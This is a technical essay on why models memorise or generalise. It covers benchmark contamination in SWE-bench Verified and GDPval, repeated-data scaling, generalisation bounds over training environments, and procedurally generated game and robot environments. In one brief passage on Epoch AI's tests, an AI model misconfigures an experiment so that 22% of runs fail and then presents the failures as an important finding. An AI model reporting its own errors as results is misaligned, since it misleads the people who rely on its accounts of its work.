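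A model should therefore retain almost nothing of a typical passage. Morris and colleagues tested this by guessing, from a model's loss on a sequence, whether the model had been trained on it. They scored the guesses on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the score was 0.96 after training on 19 million examples and 0.55 after training on 171 million. The formula they fitted to such results predicts chance performance for models with 100 or more training tokens per weight, and Llama 3 has almost 1,900.

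But this is an average, and storage is unlikely to be spread evenly across the training data. Ten billion tokens would fill 100,000 books of 100,000 tokens each. Storing a passage that occurs a thousand times takes no more room than storing one that occurs once, but it lowers the training loss on all thousand occurrences. This is presumably why the number of copies mattered so much in the experiments of Carlini and colleagues.

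Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, are small and often exist in many copies. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 problems in which a model has to fix a fault in open-source software. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, sampled these problems and found that the original human fix changed about 17 lines on average. At a dozen tokens per line, all 500 fixes would come to about 100,000 tokens, or 300,000 bits at the rate above. That is a hundred-thousandth of what the 8-billion-parameter model can store. A model may therefore retain almost nothing of the average web page and still have memorised the answers to a test.

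### Does a small model have to learn the rule?

One controlled experiment seems to contradict the finding that memorisation and generalisation grow together. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) trained four transformers on 196 single-digit additions and subtractions, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. They also trained the same designs on the capitals of 50 places, which follow no rule.

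| Weights (arithmetic version) | Missing sums solved, of 40 attempts | Capitals recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | 0 | 100% |
| 19,940 | 0 | 100% |
| 10.6 million | 0 | 100% |

The three larger networks got every training sum right and every missing one wrong. The pattern held when all four networks had the same weight penalty, and when the largest was trained for 1.5 million steps. None of the four networks solved the missing sums when it had to learn sums and capitals together. Barron and White conclude that a small network must find the underlying structure because it has no room to store the answers, whereas a larger one simply stores them.

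However, the smallest network learned little arithmetic. On sums with numbers up to 19, it got no additions right and 4.75% of subtractions, and Barron and White call its success narrow extrapolation. They also report each network's results from the point in training where it scored best on an evaluation that included the missing sums. This makes the smallest network look better, but the larger networks' results were selected the same way and they still failed.

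The smallest network probably also had enough room to memorise the answers. Each of the 196 answers is one of at most 19 numbers, so a table of them takes about 830 bits. At 3.5 bits per weight, the network's 1,460 weights could hold about 5,100 bits. This estimate is rough, because the smallest network Morris and colleagues measured had 80,000 weights. Still, something other than capacity may have kept this 1,460-weight network from memorising.

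The experiment provides little evidence about large language models in any case, because its largest network has 54,000 weights for every training sum, while Llama 3 was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens for every weight. Morris and colleagues also found that models memorise when the data fit easily within their capacity. Both studies are therefore compatible with the view that a large model needs a correspondingly large amount of varied data before its size helps it generalise.

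### Reading the same text many times

New text is in limited supply, so developers may train on the same text repeatedly. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), estimated what the repetitions are worth. If a model reads U unique tokens once and then repeats them R times, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U R* (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where R* is a constant that they estimated from experiments at about 15. Putting D′ in place of the number of tokens in an ordinary scaling law gives the predicted loss. (They made a similar correction for models that are too large for the available text.) Four passes, which means three repetitions, are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, almost as much as new text would be. Sixteen passes are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16.

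Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found that repeating text eventually does harm, whereas in this formula it only loses its value. They asked how to train on a fixed amount of text if computing power were unlimited. With the usual settings, adding passes or parameters eventually made the model overfit. They got much better results by tuning weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero at each training step. The best value was 30 times the usual one.

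Kim and colleagues also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. Averaging probably helps for the same reason it helped Cheng and Spiegel's image networks, which is that separate models make different errors where the data don't determine the right prediction. With 200 million tokens of text, the combination of repetition, strong weight decay, larger models and averaging approached a loss that their baseline would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach. They also trained a single model, an eighth of the group's size, to imitate the group, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

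The right amount of weight decay depends on how scarce the text is. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) compares several strengths. With 100 million unique tokens, a weight decay of 1.0 gives the lowest loss once training uses more than 1.1 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. With 400 million, the threshold is 1.4 × 10¹⁹. When there is enough text to train without repeating any, stronger weight decay increases the loss at every training budget. The usual value may be so low because developers chose it when they rarely repeated text.

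Training many separate models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have more recently looked for ways to get a varied group with less. *q0* (2026) raises weight decay when the learning rate falls and lowers it when the learning rate rises, so that training alternates between exploring solutions and settling on one. It then weights the models in the group by how well they jointly predict held-out text.

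So whether a larger model overfits repeated text depends partly on how it is trained. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues describes what happens at moderate numbers of passes. The later experiments show that changes in training can shift the point at which more passes or parameters do harm.

### When the answers are in the training data

All of these studies measure generalisation on text that the researchers kept out of training. Nobody can be sure that a public benchmark was kept out. If its problems and answers were in the training text, which researchers call contamination, the score partly measures training performance. The measured generalisation gap then shrinks even though the model is no better at new problems.

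Suppose that a model can solve a share a of new problems, that it has seen a share c of the test, and that it gets a share m of the seen problems right. Its score is

(1 − c) a + c m.

Suppose a model solves 60% of new problems (a) and 95% of those it has memorised (m), and it has memorised 20% of the test (c). It scores 67%. The extra 7 points come from memory but look like skill. A model that had memorised none of the test would have to solve 67% of new problems to match it.

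SWE-bench Verified is open to this problem because all its material is public. Its 500 tasks come from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a fault and the code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group blocks internet access during the test and deletes the part of each project's history that came after the fault was reported, since it contains the human fix. These measures stop a model from looking up the answer during the test, but not from recalling one it memorised in training.

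Epoch AI's results therefore show how well a model repairs familiar public software under certain conditions, but they don't separate skill from recall. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI overhauled its tools and token limits in February 2026, even though the models had learned nothing new. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and had earlier estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. In a separate review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain rate the risk of contamination as high.

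OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives direct evidence of contamination. OpenAI, which had created this version of the benchmark, used its model GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each problem. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its prompts over 15 turns, while another model checked that the prompts did not reveal too much. All three models tested reproduced the human fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Gemini produced the new code for one task, with its exact line numbers, from a prompt that contained only the task's identifier.

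OpenAI also had engineers review 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark). Many of the hidden tests required a detail that the description never mentioned. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A capable programmer who has not seen the fix will probably fail such a problem, so a correct answer may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

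OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but we can't tell from this how many points of a given score come from recall. A newer benchmark is not necessarily sounder, either. In February OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits and leakage checks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of problems. Comparing the two scores would give some idea of how much the excluded problems affect the result.

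### Writing the test again

A parallel test, made of new, private problems of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones, can measure the effect more directly. A model that has learned the skill should do about equally well on both sets, while one that relies on remembered answers should do worse on the new set. In the example above, the model would score 67% on the old test and 60% on the new one.

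The company Mercor, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, has extended GDPval in roughly this way. GDPval is a benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, part of which is public. These are five models' scores on the public tasks and on Mercor's held-out extension, in per cent:

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
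| Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

If the two sets were equally hard and graded equally strictly, the last column would estimate how much the public scores overstate each model's ability. The drops range from 13 to 27 points, but they would probably be fairly similar if the new tasks were simply harder. Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the new ones. This suggests that some models fit the public set unusually well, although the new tasks may also happen to suit Fable 5.

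A model can fit a public test in this way without having memorised any answers. Developers can train on tasks that resemble the public ones in format and style, or choose between versions of a model by their public scores. A parallel test would reveal this, but searching the training text for copies of the test would not.

### Benchmark scores and new work

Many newer tests use private or recent material but have no public counterpart. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests models on code licensed from businesses and not available on the internet. The best model, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the paper's improvement. The models could hardly have remembered the answers in either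 test, so the scores are better evidence of ability on new problems. But neither test measures how the same models would have scored on equally hard problems they had seen, so a low score may reflect hard tasks more than overfitting. Real-SWE also has only ten tasks.

The same applies to Epoch AI's tests on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the results by the standard they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the two best models in the October 2026 round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks like data analysis than on open-ended ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models reached the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged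 65%, 17 points less than Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks.

Two models with nearly the same benchmark results can thus differ considerably in new work, but the weaker one has not necessarily overfitted to the benchmarks. Hong and colleagues say that developers sometimes train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which would be a form of overfitting. They also say that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and a model may be good at those and poor at others without having memorised anything. Some of the failures they describe look like bad judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

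The success criterion can also be too lenient. METR asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review fixes that had passed the automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have accepted many of them. A model can write passing fixes that maintainers would not accept even for problems it has never seen, so removing contamination would not close this gap between the score and useful work.

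Results on new work have also improved. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional, as judged by humans. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result has risen from 2.5% when the index began to 15.8% with Fable 5. Better software around the models may account for part of the increase, but memorised answers to older benchmarks are very unlikely to have caused it.

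## What theory guarantees when training environments are the sample

A private test measures how a model performs on new problems, but someone has to write those problems first. A generalisation bound uses only the training results. For an agent that will face unfamiliar environments, the sample is the set of environments it trained in, and the strength of the guarantee depends on the number of environments in that set.

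### Counting environments

Suppose that developers draw N training environments independently from some source, and that the agent will later face further draws from the same source. The bound for models with short descriptions then applies with N in place of the number of data points. Fix a code for policies in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that takes ℓ bits to describe satisfies

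gap ≤ √( (ℓ ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N ).

Scores again run from 0 to 1. For a policy of 1,000 bits and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these limits:

| Training environments | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap allowed | 1.87 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.019 |

The bound guarantees nothing with 100 environments. Increasing the number of environments a hundredfold makes it ten times tighter. 1,000 bits is only 125 bytes, or about two lines of code.

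More play in the same environments does not shrink this limit. It measures the agent's scores there more precisely, but it leaves open how typical those environments are. Take one fixed policy. Let v be the variance of its average score between environments, and w the variance between attempts within an environment. If the agent makes m attempts in each of N environments, the variance of its measured average is

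v/N + w/(Nm).

Extra attempts reduce only the term with w. Suppose the policy always succeeds in half of all environments and always fails in the other half, so v is 0.25 and w is zero. With 25 training environments, the measured success rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, however many times the agent plays each one.

More play in the same environments may still produce a better policy, but *RLVE* (2025) suggests that its benefits are limited for language models too. Each of its training environments can generate an unlimited number of problems, yet all four models tested performed better on 50 held-out environments as the number of training environments grew.

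### A guarantee for robots

Majumdar, Farid and Sonar (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Control*, turned a bound of this kind into a training method. In one example, a simulated vehicle has to cross a field of 20 to 40 cylindrical obstacles, using a sensor that measures distances along 20 rays. They call each field an environment. Strictly, the fields are tasks in one environment, since the vehicle moves and is scored the same way in all of them. The bound applies either way, because N is the number of whatever the experimenter samples, and the guarantee covers new draws of the same kind.

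The method starts from a prior P₀, a probability distribution over policies that the designer chooses before seeing any training field. The prior can express a hunch about what works, but the guarantee holds even if the hunch is wrong. Training then produces another distribution, P, from which the robot draws its policy. If the cost of a run is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, then with probability at least 1 − δ

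expected cost ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ).

The KL term is the usual PAC-Bayes penalty for moving away from the prior. Training minimises the whole right-hand side of the bound. Concentrating P on the policies that did best in the training fields lowers the training cost but raises the penalty, so training does this only while the drop in cost exceeds the rise in the penalty. A slightly tighter version of the bound then gives the final guarantee.

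The vehicle had only 50 possible policies, which differed in how sharply they steered it away from nearby obstacles. The prior gave all 50 the same probability. Majumdar and colleagues set δ to 0.01 and estimated the actual success rates from 100,000 more fields.

| Training fields | Guaranteed success | Estimated actual success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 82.2% | 91.3% |
| 500 | 86.5% | 91.6% |
| 1,000 | 87.9% | 91.2% |
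| 10,000 | 90.4% | 91.7% |

A hundred fields are enough for a useful guarantee because specifying one of 50 policies takes less than 6 bits. With so few policies to choose from, adding more fields mostly strengthens the guarantee, while the actual success rate hardly changes down the table.

The method also works with neural networks, though the guarantee is looser. For a robot arm that learned to grasp 2,000 simulated objects, the guaranteed success rate on new objects was 70.6%, and the arm grasped 82.0% of 1,000 new objects. The same network trained without the penalty grasped about 78%, so the penalty seems to have reduced overfitting as well as providing a guarantee.

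Majumdar and colleagues also allow the test fields to come from a different distribution than the training fields. Let D be the training distribution and D′ the test distribution, with KL(D′‖D) at most B. If the failure rate under D is at most c, the failure rate under D′ is at most the largest c′ with KL(c′‖c) ≤ B, where this second KL is between two biased coins with probabilities c′ and c. In their example, B is 0.0819, and the test obstacles have an average radius 11 centimetres larger than the training obstacles. Using 5,000 training fields, they guaranteed a success rate of at least 80.3% for every test distribution within the limit. The estimated success rate on the one they tried was 91.8%.

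Without a shift, 5,000 fields gave a guarantee of 93.0% success. More training fields would recover little of what the guarantee loses under the shift. Even if the failure rate under D were known to be exactly 5.4%, roughly the estimated value, the formula would still allow a failure rate of 17% after a shift of this size.

The size of the shift also has to be known, and it is infinite if D′ contains anything D never produces, such as CoinRun levels with the coin in a new place.

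### Enough tasks, or the right ones

The vehicle had to succeed in a new field on its first attempt. If an agent is allowed to practise first, training can supply something that makes later learning faster, such as a good set of features, rather than a finished policy.

Baxter (2000) analysed learning at these two levels in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. He uses "environment" for the whole source of tasks, and each task is an ordinary learning problem, such as telling the letter A from other characters. The learner sees n tasks, with m examples of each, and uses them to choose a hypothesis space, the set of candidate models it will search when given a new task. For character recognition, a good space might contain only models that ignore small rotations of the image, because ignoring them helps with every letter.

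Baxter proves that both numbers have to be large enough. The learner needs many tasks to find out what the source is like, and many examples to find out what each task is like. For features learned by a neural network, the number of tasks required is of order b, and the number of examples per task is of order

a + b/n,

where a is the number of examples that a task needs once the learner has the right features, and b measures the complexity of the feature sets it can choose from.

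Ignoring constants, if a is 100 and b is 10,000, a learner with a single task needs 10,100 examples. With 100 tasks it needs only 200 examples of each, because examples from every task help it find the shared features. But guaranteeing that those features will suit a new task requires about 10,000 tasks. Training on several tasks together can therefore reduce the number of examples needed for each, even with far too few tasks to guarantee that the features will suit a new one.

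Even then, the guarantee covers only the average error across new tasks. If that average is at most 5%, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 50%. These guarantees are also upper bounds, so results can be better in practice. Baxter describes an experiment in which a similarity measure learned from 400 Japanese characters also worked for learning 2,600 others.

A later bound by Maurer and colleagues has an error term that shrinks with the number of training tasks but not with the number of examples of each. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, point out that this cannot explain why transfer often works in practice from a few tasks with a great deal of data. They get a better result by assuming more about how the tasks are related. In their model, every task first computes the same features h(x) from an input x and then applies a simple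 function of its own. The learner sees n examples of each of t tasks, followed by m examples of a new one. Up to constants and logarithms, its error on the new task exceeds the best possible by at most

(1/ν) √( (C(H) + t C(F)) / nt ) + √( C(F) / m ).

C(H) measures the complexity of the possible features, and C(F) measures that of the possible task functions. The number ν measures task diversity. Each wrong set of features the learner might end up with causes some average error on the training tasks and some error on the worst new task, and ν is roughly the smallest ratio of the first error to the second.

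Here, more examples of the old tasks do help, because the first term falls as n grows. This does not contradict the bound that counts environments, which holds without any assumption about how environments are related. Tripuraneni and colleagues add the assumption that the training tasks together use every feature a new task may need.

Suppose two features, h₁ and h₂, vary independently with variance 1, and each task is to predict a weighted sum of them. The learner has found h₁ but missed h₂ entirely. The new task is to predict h₂.

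| Training tasks | Weights on h₁ and h₂ | Average squared error in training | Squared error on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 near-identical ones | 1 and 0.01, or 1 and −0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 2 varied ones | 1 and 0; 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

On the thousand tasks, missing h₂ adds almost no error, so training barely pushes the model to learn it. On the two varied tasks, missing it adds a large error. The diversity ν is 0.0001 for the thousand tasks and 0.5 for the varied pair, and adding another thousand tasks of the first kind would not raise their ν. In general, the weight vectors of linear tasks have to span the whole feature space. A thousand web shops that differ only in their stock may resemble the near-identical tasks, while a web shop and a code repository may be more like the varied pair.

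*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It compared training a language model on 20,000 problems from one programming environment with training it on 20,000 spread across four. Training on four environments gave better results on mathematics tests, which were outside the training domain. Both sets were the same size, so the gain presumably came from the variety.

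The same reasoning applies when a model learns from examples in its input. *Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) adapts the definition of diversity to this case. With few tasks and very long prompts, a model can reach the lowest possible error on the training tasks and still improve little on new ones. In the paper's experiments, however, transfer worked with a fairly small number of tasks, and it improved as the new task became more similar to the training tasks.

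### Acting without knowing which environment it is

A bound on the generalisation gap doesn't help decide what kind of policy to look for. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) shows that the best policy for the training environments can be the wrong kind for new ones, even when both are drawn from the same distribution.

Their example is a robot that feeds the otters in zoos it has never visited. It can find them by looking through enclosure windows until it sees otters, which works 95% of the time, or by reading a hand-drawn map. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so training favours the map. In new zoos it will misread some maps, and if that happens more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would work better.

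Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea by turning image classification into a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a garment and guesses which of ten types it is. It loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing about the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. They trained a DQN agent on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures, it either gave the right answer at once or repeated the same wrong answer until the round ended. They also tried one version that guessed at random after a first mistake and another that worked by elimination. All three did equally well in training, but the two alternatives did better on new pictures.

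Suppose that, given what the agent has learned, a new picture has a 64% chance of being a shirt, 16% of being a T-shirt, 16% of being a pullover and 4% of being a coat.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses, with no time limit |
|---|---|
| Always say "shirt" | Infinite (7.2 with a limit of 20 guesses) |
| Guess uniformly among these four labels | 3 |
| Guess each label with its own probability | 3 |
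| Guess in proportion to the square root of the probability | 2.24 |
| Eliminate labels, starting with the likeliest | 0.6 |

Guessing each label in proportion to the square root of its probability is the best strategy for an agent that cannot remember its earlier guesses. If such an agent picks label y with probability π_y, and y is correct, it makes 1/π_y − 1 mistakes on average before guessing correctly. Weighting this by the probability p_y that y is correct gives Σ p_y/π_y − 1, which is smallest when π_y is proportional to √p_y. In the example, the agent should say "shirt" four times out of nine, "T-shirt" and "pullover" twice each, and "coat" once. An agent with memory does much better by ruling out labels it has already tried. In ordinary classification, with one guess per picture, the best guess would always be "shirt".

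Many different environments could come next after a finite set of training environments. Ghosh and colleagues treat a new episode as a random draw from these possibilities, each weighted by its probability given the training data. The agent can observe its situation but not which environment it is in. They call this problem an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observed Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which something relevant is hidden, and "epistemic" means it is hidden only because the agent has not learned enough. If the probabilities are right, a policy's expected score in this problem equals its expected score at test time.

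The best policy may then be suboptimal in every environment. Suppose environments A and B are equally likely. One button earns a point in A and loses two in B, another does the reverse, and waiting earns nothing. An agent without memory should always wait, even though waiting is optimal in neither environment. An agent with memory should press one of the buttons once. It loses half a point on average, but learns which environment it is in and can earn a point at every later step.

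Ghosh and colleagues used this analysis to design a method that trains four policies on different, overlapping subsets of the training levels and penalises each for departing from the combination of all four. In tests on four procedurally generated games, with 200 training levels each, the method clearly beat PPO on unseen levels in three games and matched it in the fourth. When trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, PPO ended up worse on new mazes than the untrained policy it started from, while the new method did not deteriorate this way. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely represent everything the agent does not know.

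More training environments reduce this uncertainty, and with enough zoos the robot would learn to read the maps reliably. Adding environments may also change which behaviour training rewards. An agent that keeps returning to a small set of environments can do well by remembering them, but if nearly every episode takes place somewhere new, memory of old episodes is less useful and the agent starts to benefit from looking around before acting.

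### When similar environments are still hard

A small generalisation gap is of little use if the agent cannot find a policy that does well even across the training environments. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that finding such a policy can be intractable even when the environments look almost alike and each is easy to solve on its own.

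The Weak Proximity condition applies to environments with the same states and actions, in which an episode lasts H steps and earns at most 1 point in total. It requires that the rewards and the effects of actions differ only slightly between environments at every step, and that a single policy does nearly as well as possible from the starting state in all of them. If the differences at each step are much smaller than 1/H, their total over an episode is small, so a good policy for one environment is good for all. This reasoning no longer holds when the differences are about as large as 1/H.

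The proof uses a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each step. Halfway down, the tree has divided into 2^(H/2 − 1) branches, or about 524,000 when the episode length H is 40 steps. Every branch contains one path that earns the full point. This path is in the same place in every environment for only one branch, and its place varies between environments for all the others.

An agent can solve any one environment with little work by searching any branch, but the path it finds will almost certainly be useless in the others. To find the path that works in all of them, it has to search the branches one by one. That work grows exponentially with episode length, even if the agent can jump to any state and draw as many new environments as it wants.

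A path of 40 left-or-right choices takes 40 bits to describe, so by the formula at the start, 1,000 environments are enough to keep the gap below 0.13 for every path. Overfitting is therefore not the obstacle here, and the agent could easily recognise the right path if it came across it.

Strong Proximity removes the difficulty by requiring the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. The agent can then build its policy one step at a time. At each step it samples some environments, estimates how much reward it could still collect after each action, and takes the action with the highest average. Under this condition, the action that looks best on average cannot lead the agent away from the shared solution. The procedure fails in the tree because both directions lead to a full point in every environment, so the agent cannot tell from its estimates which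 branch holds the shared path.

The number of environments this takes at each step is

(H²/ε²) ln(2H|A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions and ε the permitted error. For 40 steps, two actions, an error of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 1.3 million environments per step. This grows far more slowly with H than the exponential search does, but it is hardly a small number. The proof also requires every action to have the same, fully predictable effect in all environments, although the rewards may differ by any amount. Malik and colleagues call this a toy setting, and they expect the exact condition for efficient generalisation to lie somewhere between the two they studied.

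### Which assumptions fail for language models

The bound based on the number of environments assumes that training environments are drawn independently from the same source as the test cases. Experiments on language-model agents rarely come close to meeting this assumption. Xi and colleagues selected their five environments as representative examples, and *Paying Less Generalization Tax* trains in one environment at a time because few are publicly available. Even five environments drawn at random would be too few, because the bound would allow a gap of 0.55 at δ = 0.05 even for a single policy chosen before training.

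Sampling tasks is much easier. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives bounds for language models that train on automatically scored attempts, including attempts with several rounds of interaction. The same prompt can lead to different attempts because a language model generates words partly at random. The proof treats the random numbers as part of the input. Once they are fixed, the prompt and the environment's responses determine the attempt, and the usual kind of argument applies. The sampled unit is then the prompt, so the guarantee covers new prompts from the same source. A similar bound holds for a different source if scored examples from it are available. The proof does not cover tools that change while the model is using them, or environments whose rules shift between training and deployment.

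Language models are also far larger than a 1,000-bit policy. A PAC-Bayes bound can reduce the penalty for size by using the pretrained model as the prior, so that the penalty depends only on how far later training moves the model from it. But a valid prior must not depend on the sampled environments. If the pretraining text contained those environments' source code or solutions to their tasks, the prior is invalid for the same reason that a benchmark is invalid when its test data appears in the training set.

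Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs and differ only in what the model should do with them. Agent environments don't meet this assumption. An agent sees product pages in a web shop but programs and error messages in a code repository, and what it sees also depends on its earlier actions. The idea that training should cover every skill a new environment may need still makes sense, but nobody can compute ν for a set of such environments.

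The hardness result does not carry over directly either, because the state descriptions in Malik and colleagues' tree contain no hint of where the reward is. Real environments contain many hints, such as a button marked "Checkout" or an error message that names the faulty line, and a language model has learned what many of them mean from its pretraining text.

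## Games and simulated worlds: the number of environments and the size of the model

Video games come closer to meeting the assumptions behind these bounds. A program can draw any number of levels independently from one distribution, so researchers can measure how many levels an agent needs before it does as well on new levels as on those it trained on. They know less about how that number depends on the size of the agent's network.

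### Ten thousand levels

Procgen is a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels, of which CoinRun was the first. Each game is an environment, and its levels are tasks. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, made training sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels for each game. They trained an agent on each set with PPO for 200 million steps and tested it on unseen levels. The average training time per level therefore ranged from 2 million steps for the smallest set to 2,000 for the largest.

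In almost every Procgen game, the agents overfitted badly to small training sets, and closing the generalisation gap took as many as 10,000 levels. The agents still generalised far better than the theory guarantees. With 10,000 levels, the bound for short descriptions guarantees nothing about a policy that takes more than about 29,000 bits to describe, or about 900 32-bit weights. *RLVE* cites the Procgen result as a precedent for its finding about language models.

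In many of the games, training scores also rose with the number of levels once the training set passed a certain size. Usually a larger data set is harder to fit, so the training score falls. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an implicit curriculum. The levels of a game vary widely in difficulty, and an agent that learns a general skill on the easy ones can use it on the harder ones, whereas memorised solutions to the easy levels would not help it there.

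Training scores do not always rise in this way. Li, Peng and colleagues (*Improving the Generalization of End-to-End Driving through Procedural Generation*, 2020) built a driving simulator that assembles roads from seven kinds of block, such as roundabouts and ramps. They trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 generated scenes, which they call environments although the rules of driving stay the same. As the number of training scenes grew, success on new scenes kept rising but training performance fell. Perhaps an agent can learn a single road without help from easier ones, so extra roads only make the training set harder to fit.

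Agents also overfitted on safety. In a version where crashes added a penalty but did not end the attempt, agents trained on few scenes had low penalties on those scenes and high ones on new scenes.

An agent can also look competent without having learned anything general. Cobbe and colleagues trained some agents on levels in a fixed order, where finishing one level led to the next and any failure ended the attempt. In most games, the agents became good at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game as a whole.

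Variety also matters when agents learn by imitation. In *Using Offline Data to Speed Up Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Andres, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) had agents imitate recorded play in two Procgen games, and found that the diversity of the recordings mattered more than the quality of play.

### What the generator produces

Training on 10,000 levels from one generator prepares an agent for other levels from that generator, but the agent may face levels made another way. Justesen and colleagues wrote generators for four games that can each produce roughly 10⁸ to 10²⁴ levels, depending on the difficulty setting. The agents got a new level at every attempt. The table gives their average scores as a share of the maximum, under whichever of two training schedules worked better.

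| Game | Hardest generated levels | Five levels designed by people |
|---|---|---|
| Solarfox | 63% | 62% |
| Zelda | 66% | 29% |
| Boulderdash | 28% | 14% |
| Frogs | 57% | 0% |

Transfer was absent in Frogs and almost perfect in Solarfox, though the Solarfox result comes from a single training run. The number of levels can't explain the difference. Justesen and colleagues conclude that transfer to human-made levels depends heavily on the design of the generator. In one test on Zelda, a slight difference in the kind of level mattered more than the number of levels. An agent trained on just four human-made levels scored 1.91 out of 8 on the fifth, while an agent trained for equally long on an unlimited supply of generated levels, with the difficulty adjusted to its performance, scored 0.96.

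Robotics experiments show the same pattern with two kinds of variation, scenes and objects. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), robots practised with one object in a growing number of scenes. Their success in unseen scenes rose by 36.5 percentage points with one training method and 31 with another, but with unseen objects they did worse than before this training. The study also compared training on eight scenes with training on eight objects. Robots trained on varied scenes did 6.6 points better in unseen scenes, and those trained on varied objects did 9.4 points better with unseen objects.

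Varied training can help somewhat even outside the range of conditions it covers. Li and colleagues trained one driving agent at a traffic density of 0.1 and another at densities between 0 and 0.4. The second agent did better even at densities of 0.5 and 0.6, which neither had trained on.

The same action has different effects in different robot bodies, so each body amounts to a separate environment. *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) trained controllers on 25, 50, 75 or 100 simulated robots and found that performance on unseen robots rose with the number of training robots. On sloping ground, it rose faster for a new network design than for an older one, so the value of an extra environment depends partly on the model.

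One response to the generator problem is to make the generator broad enough to include the tests. In *Kinetix*, Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints and thrusters. In every puzzle, the agent must make a green shape touch a blue one while keeping the green shape away from red ones. The tests were 74 hand-made levels, including versions of pinball and a lunar lander, all of which the generator could in principle have produced.

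Many random puzzles are trivial or impossible, so the training procedure repeatedly estimated the agent's success rate p on new levels and chose those with a high value of p(1 − p). This value is largest when the agent succeeds half the time and zero when it always or never succeeds. After 5 billion steps, agents solved most of the unseen small levels and fewer of the medium ones, but progressed slowly and unevenly on the large ones. The large levels were harder, and Matthews and colleagues think that large random puzzles are also more often impossible, which leaves less for the agent to learn from. Making generated levels more complex can therefore make them less useful for training.

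### Larger networks on 500 levels

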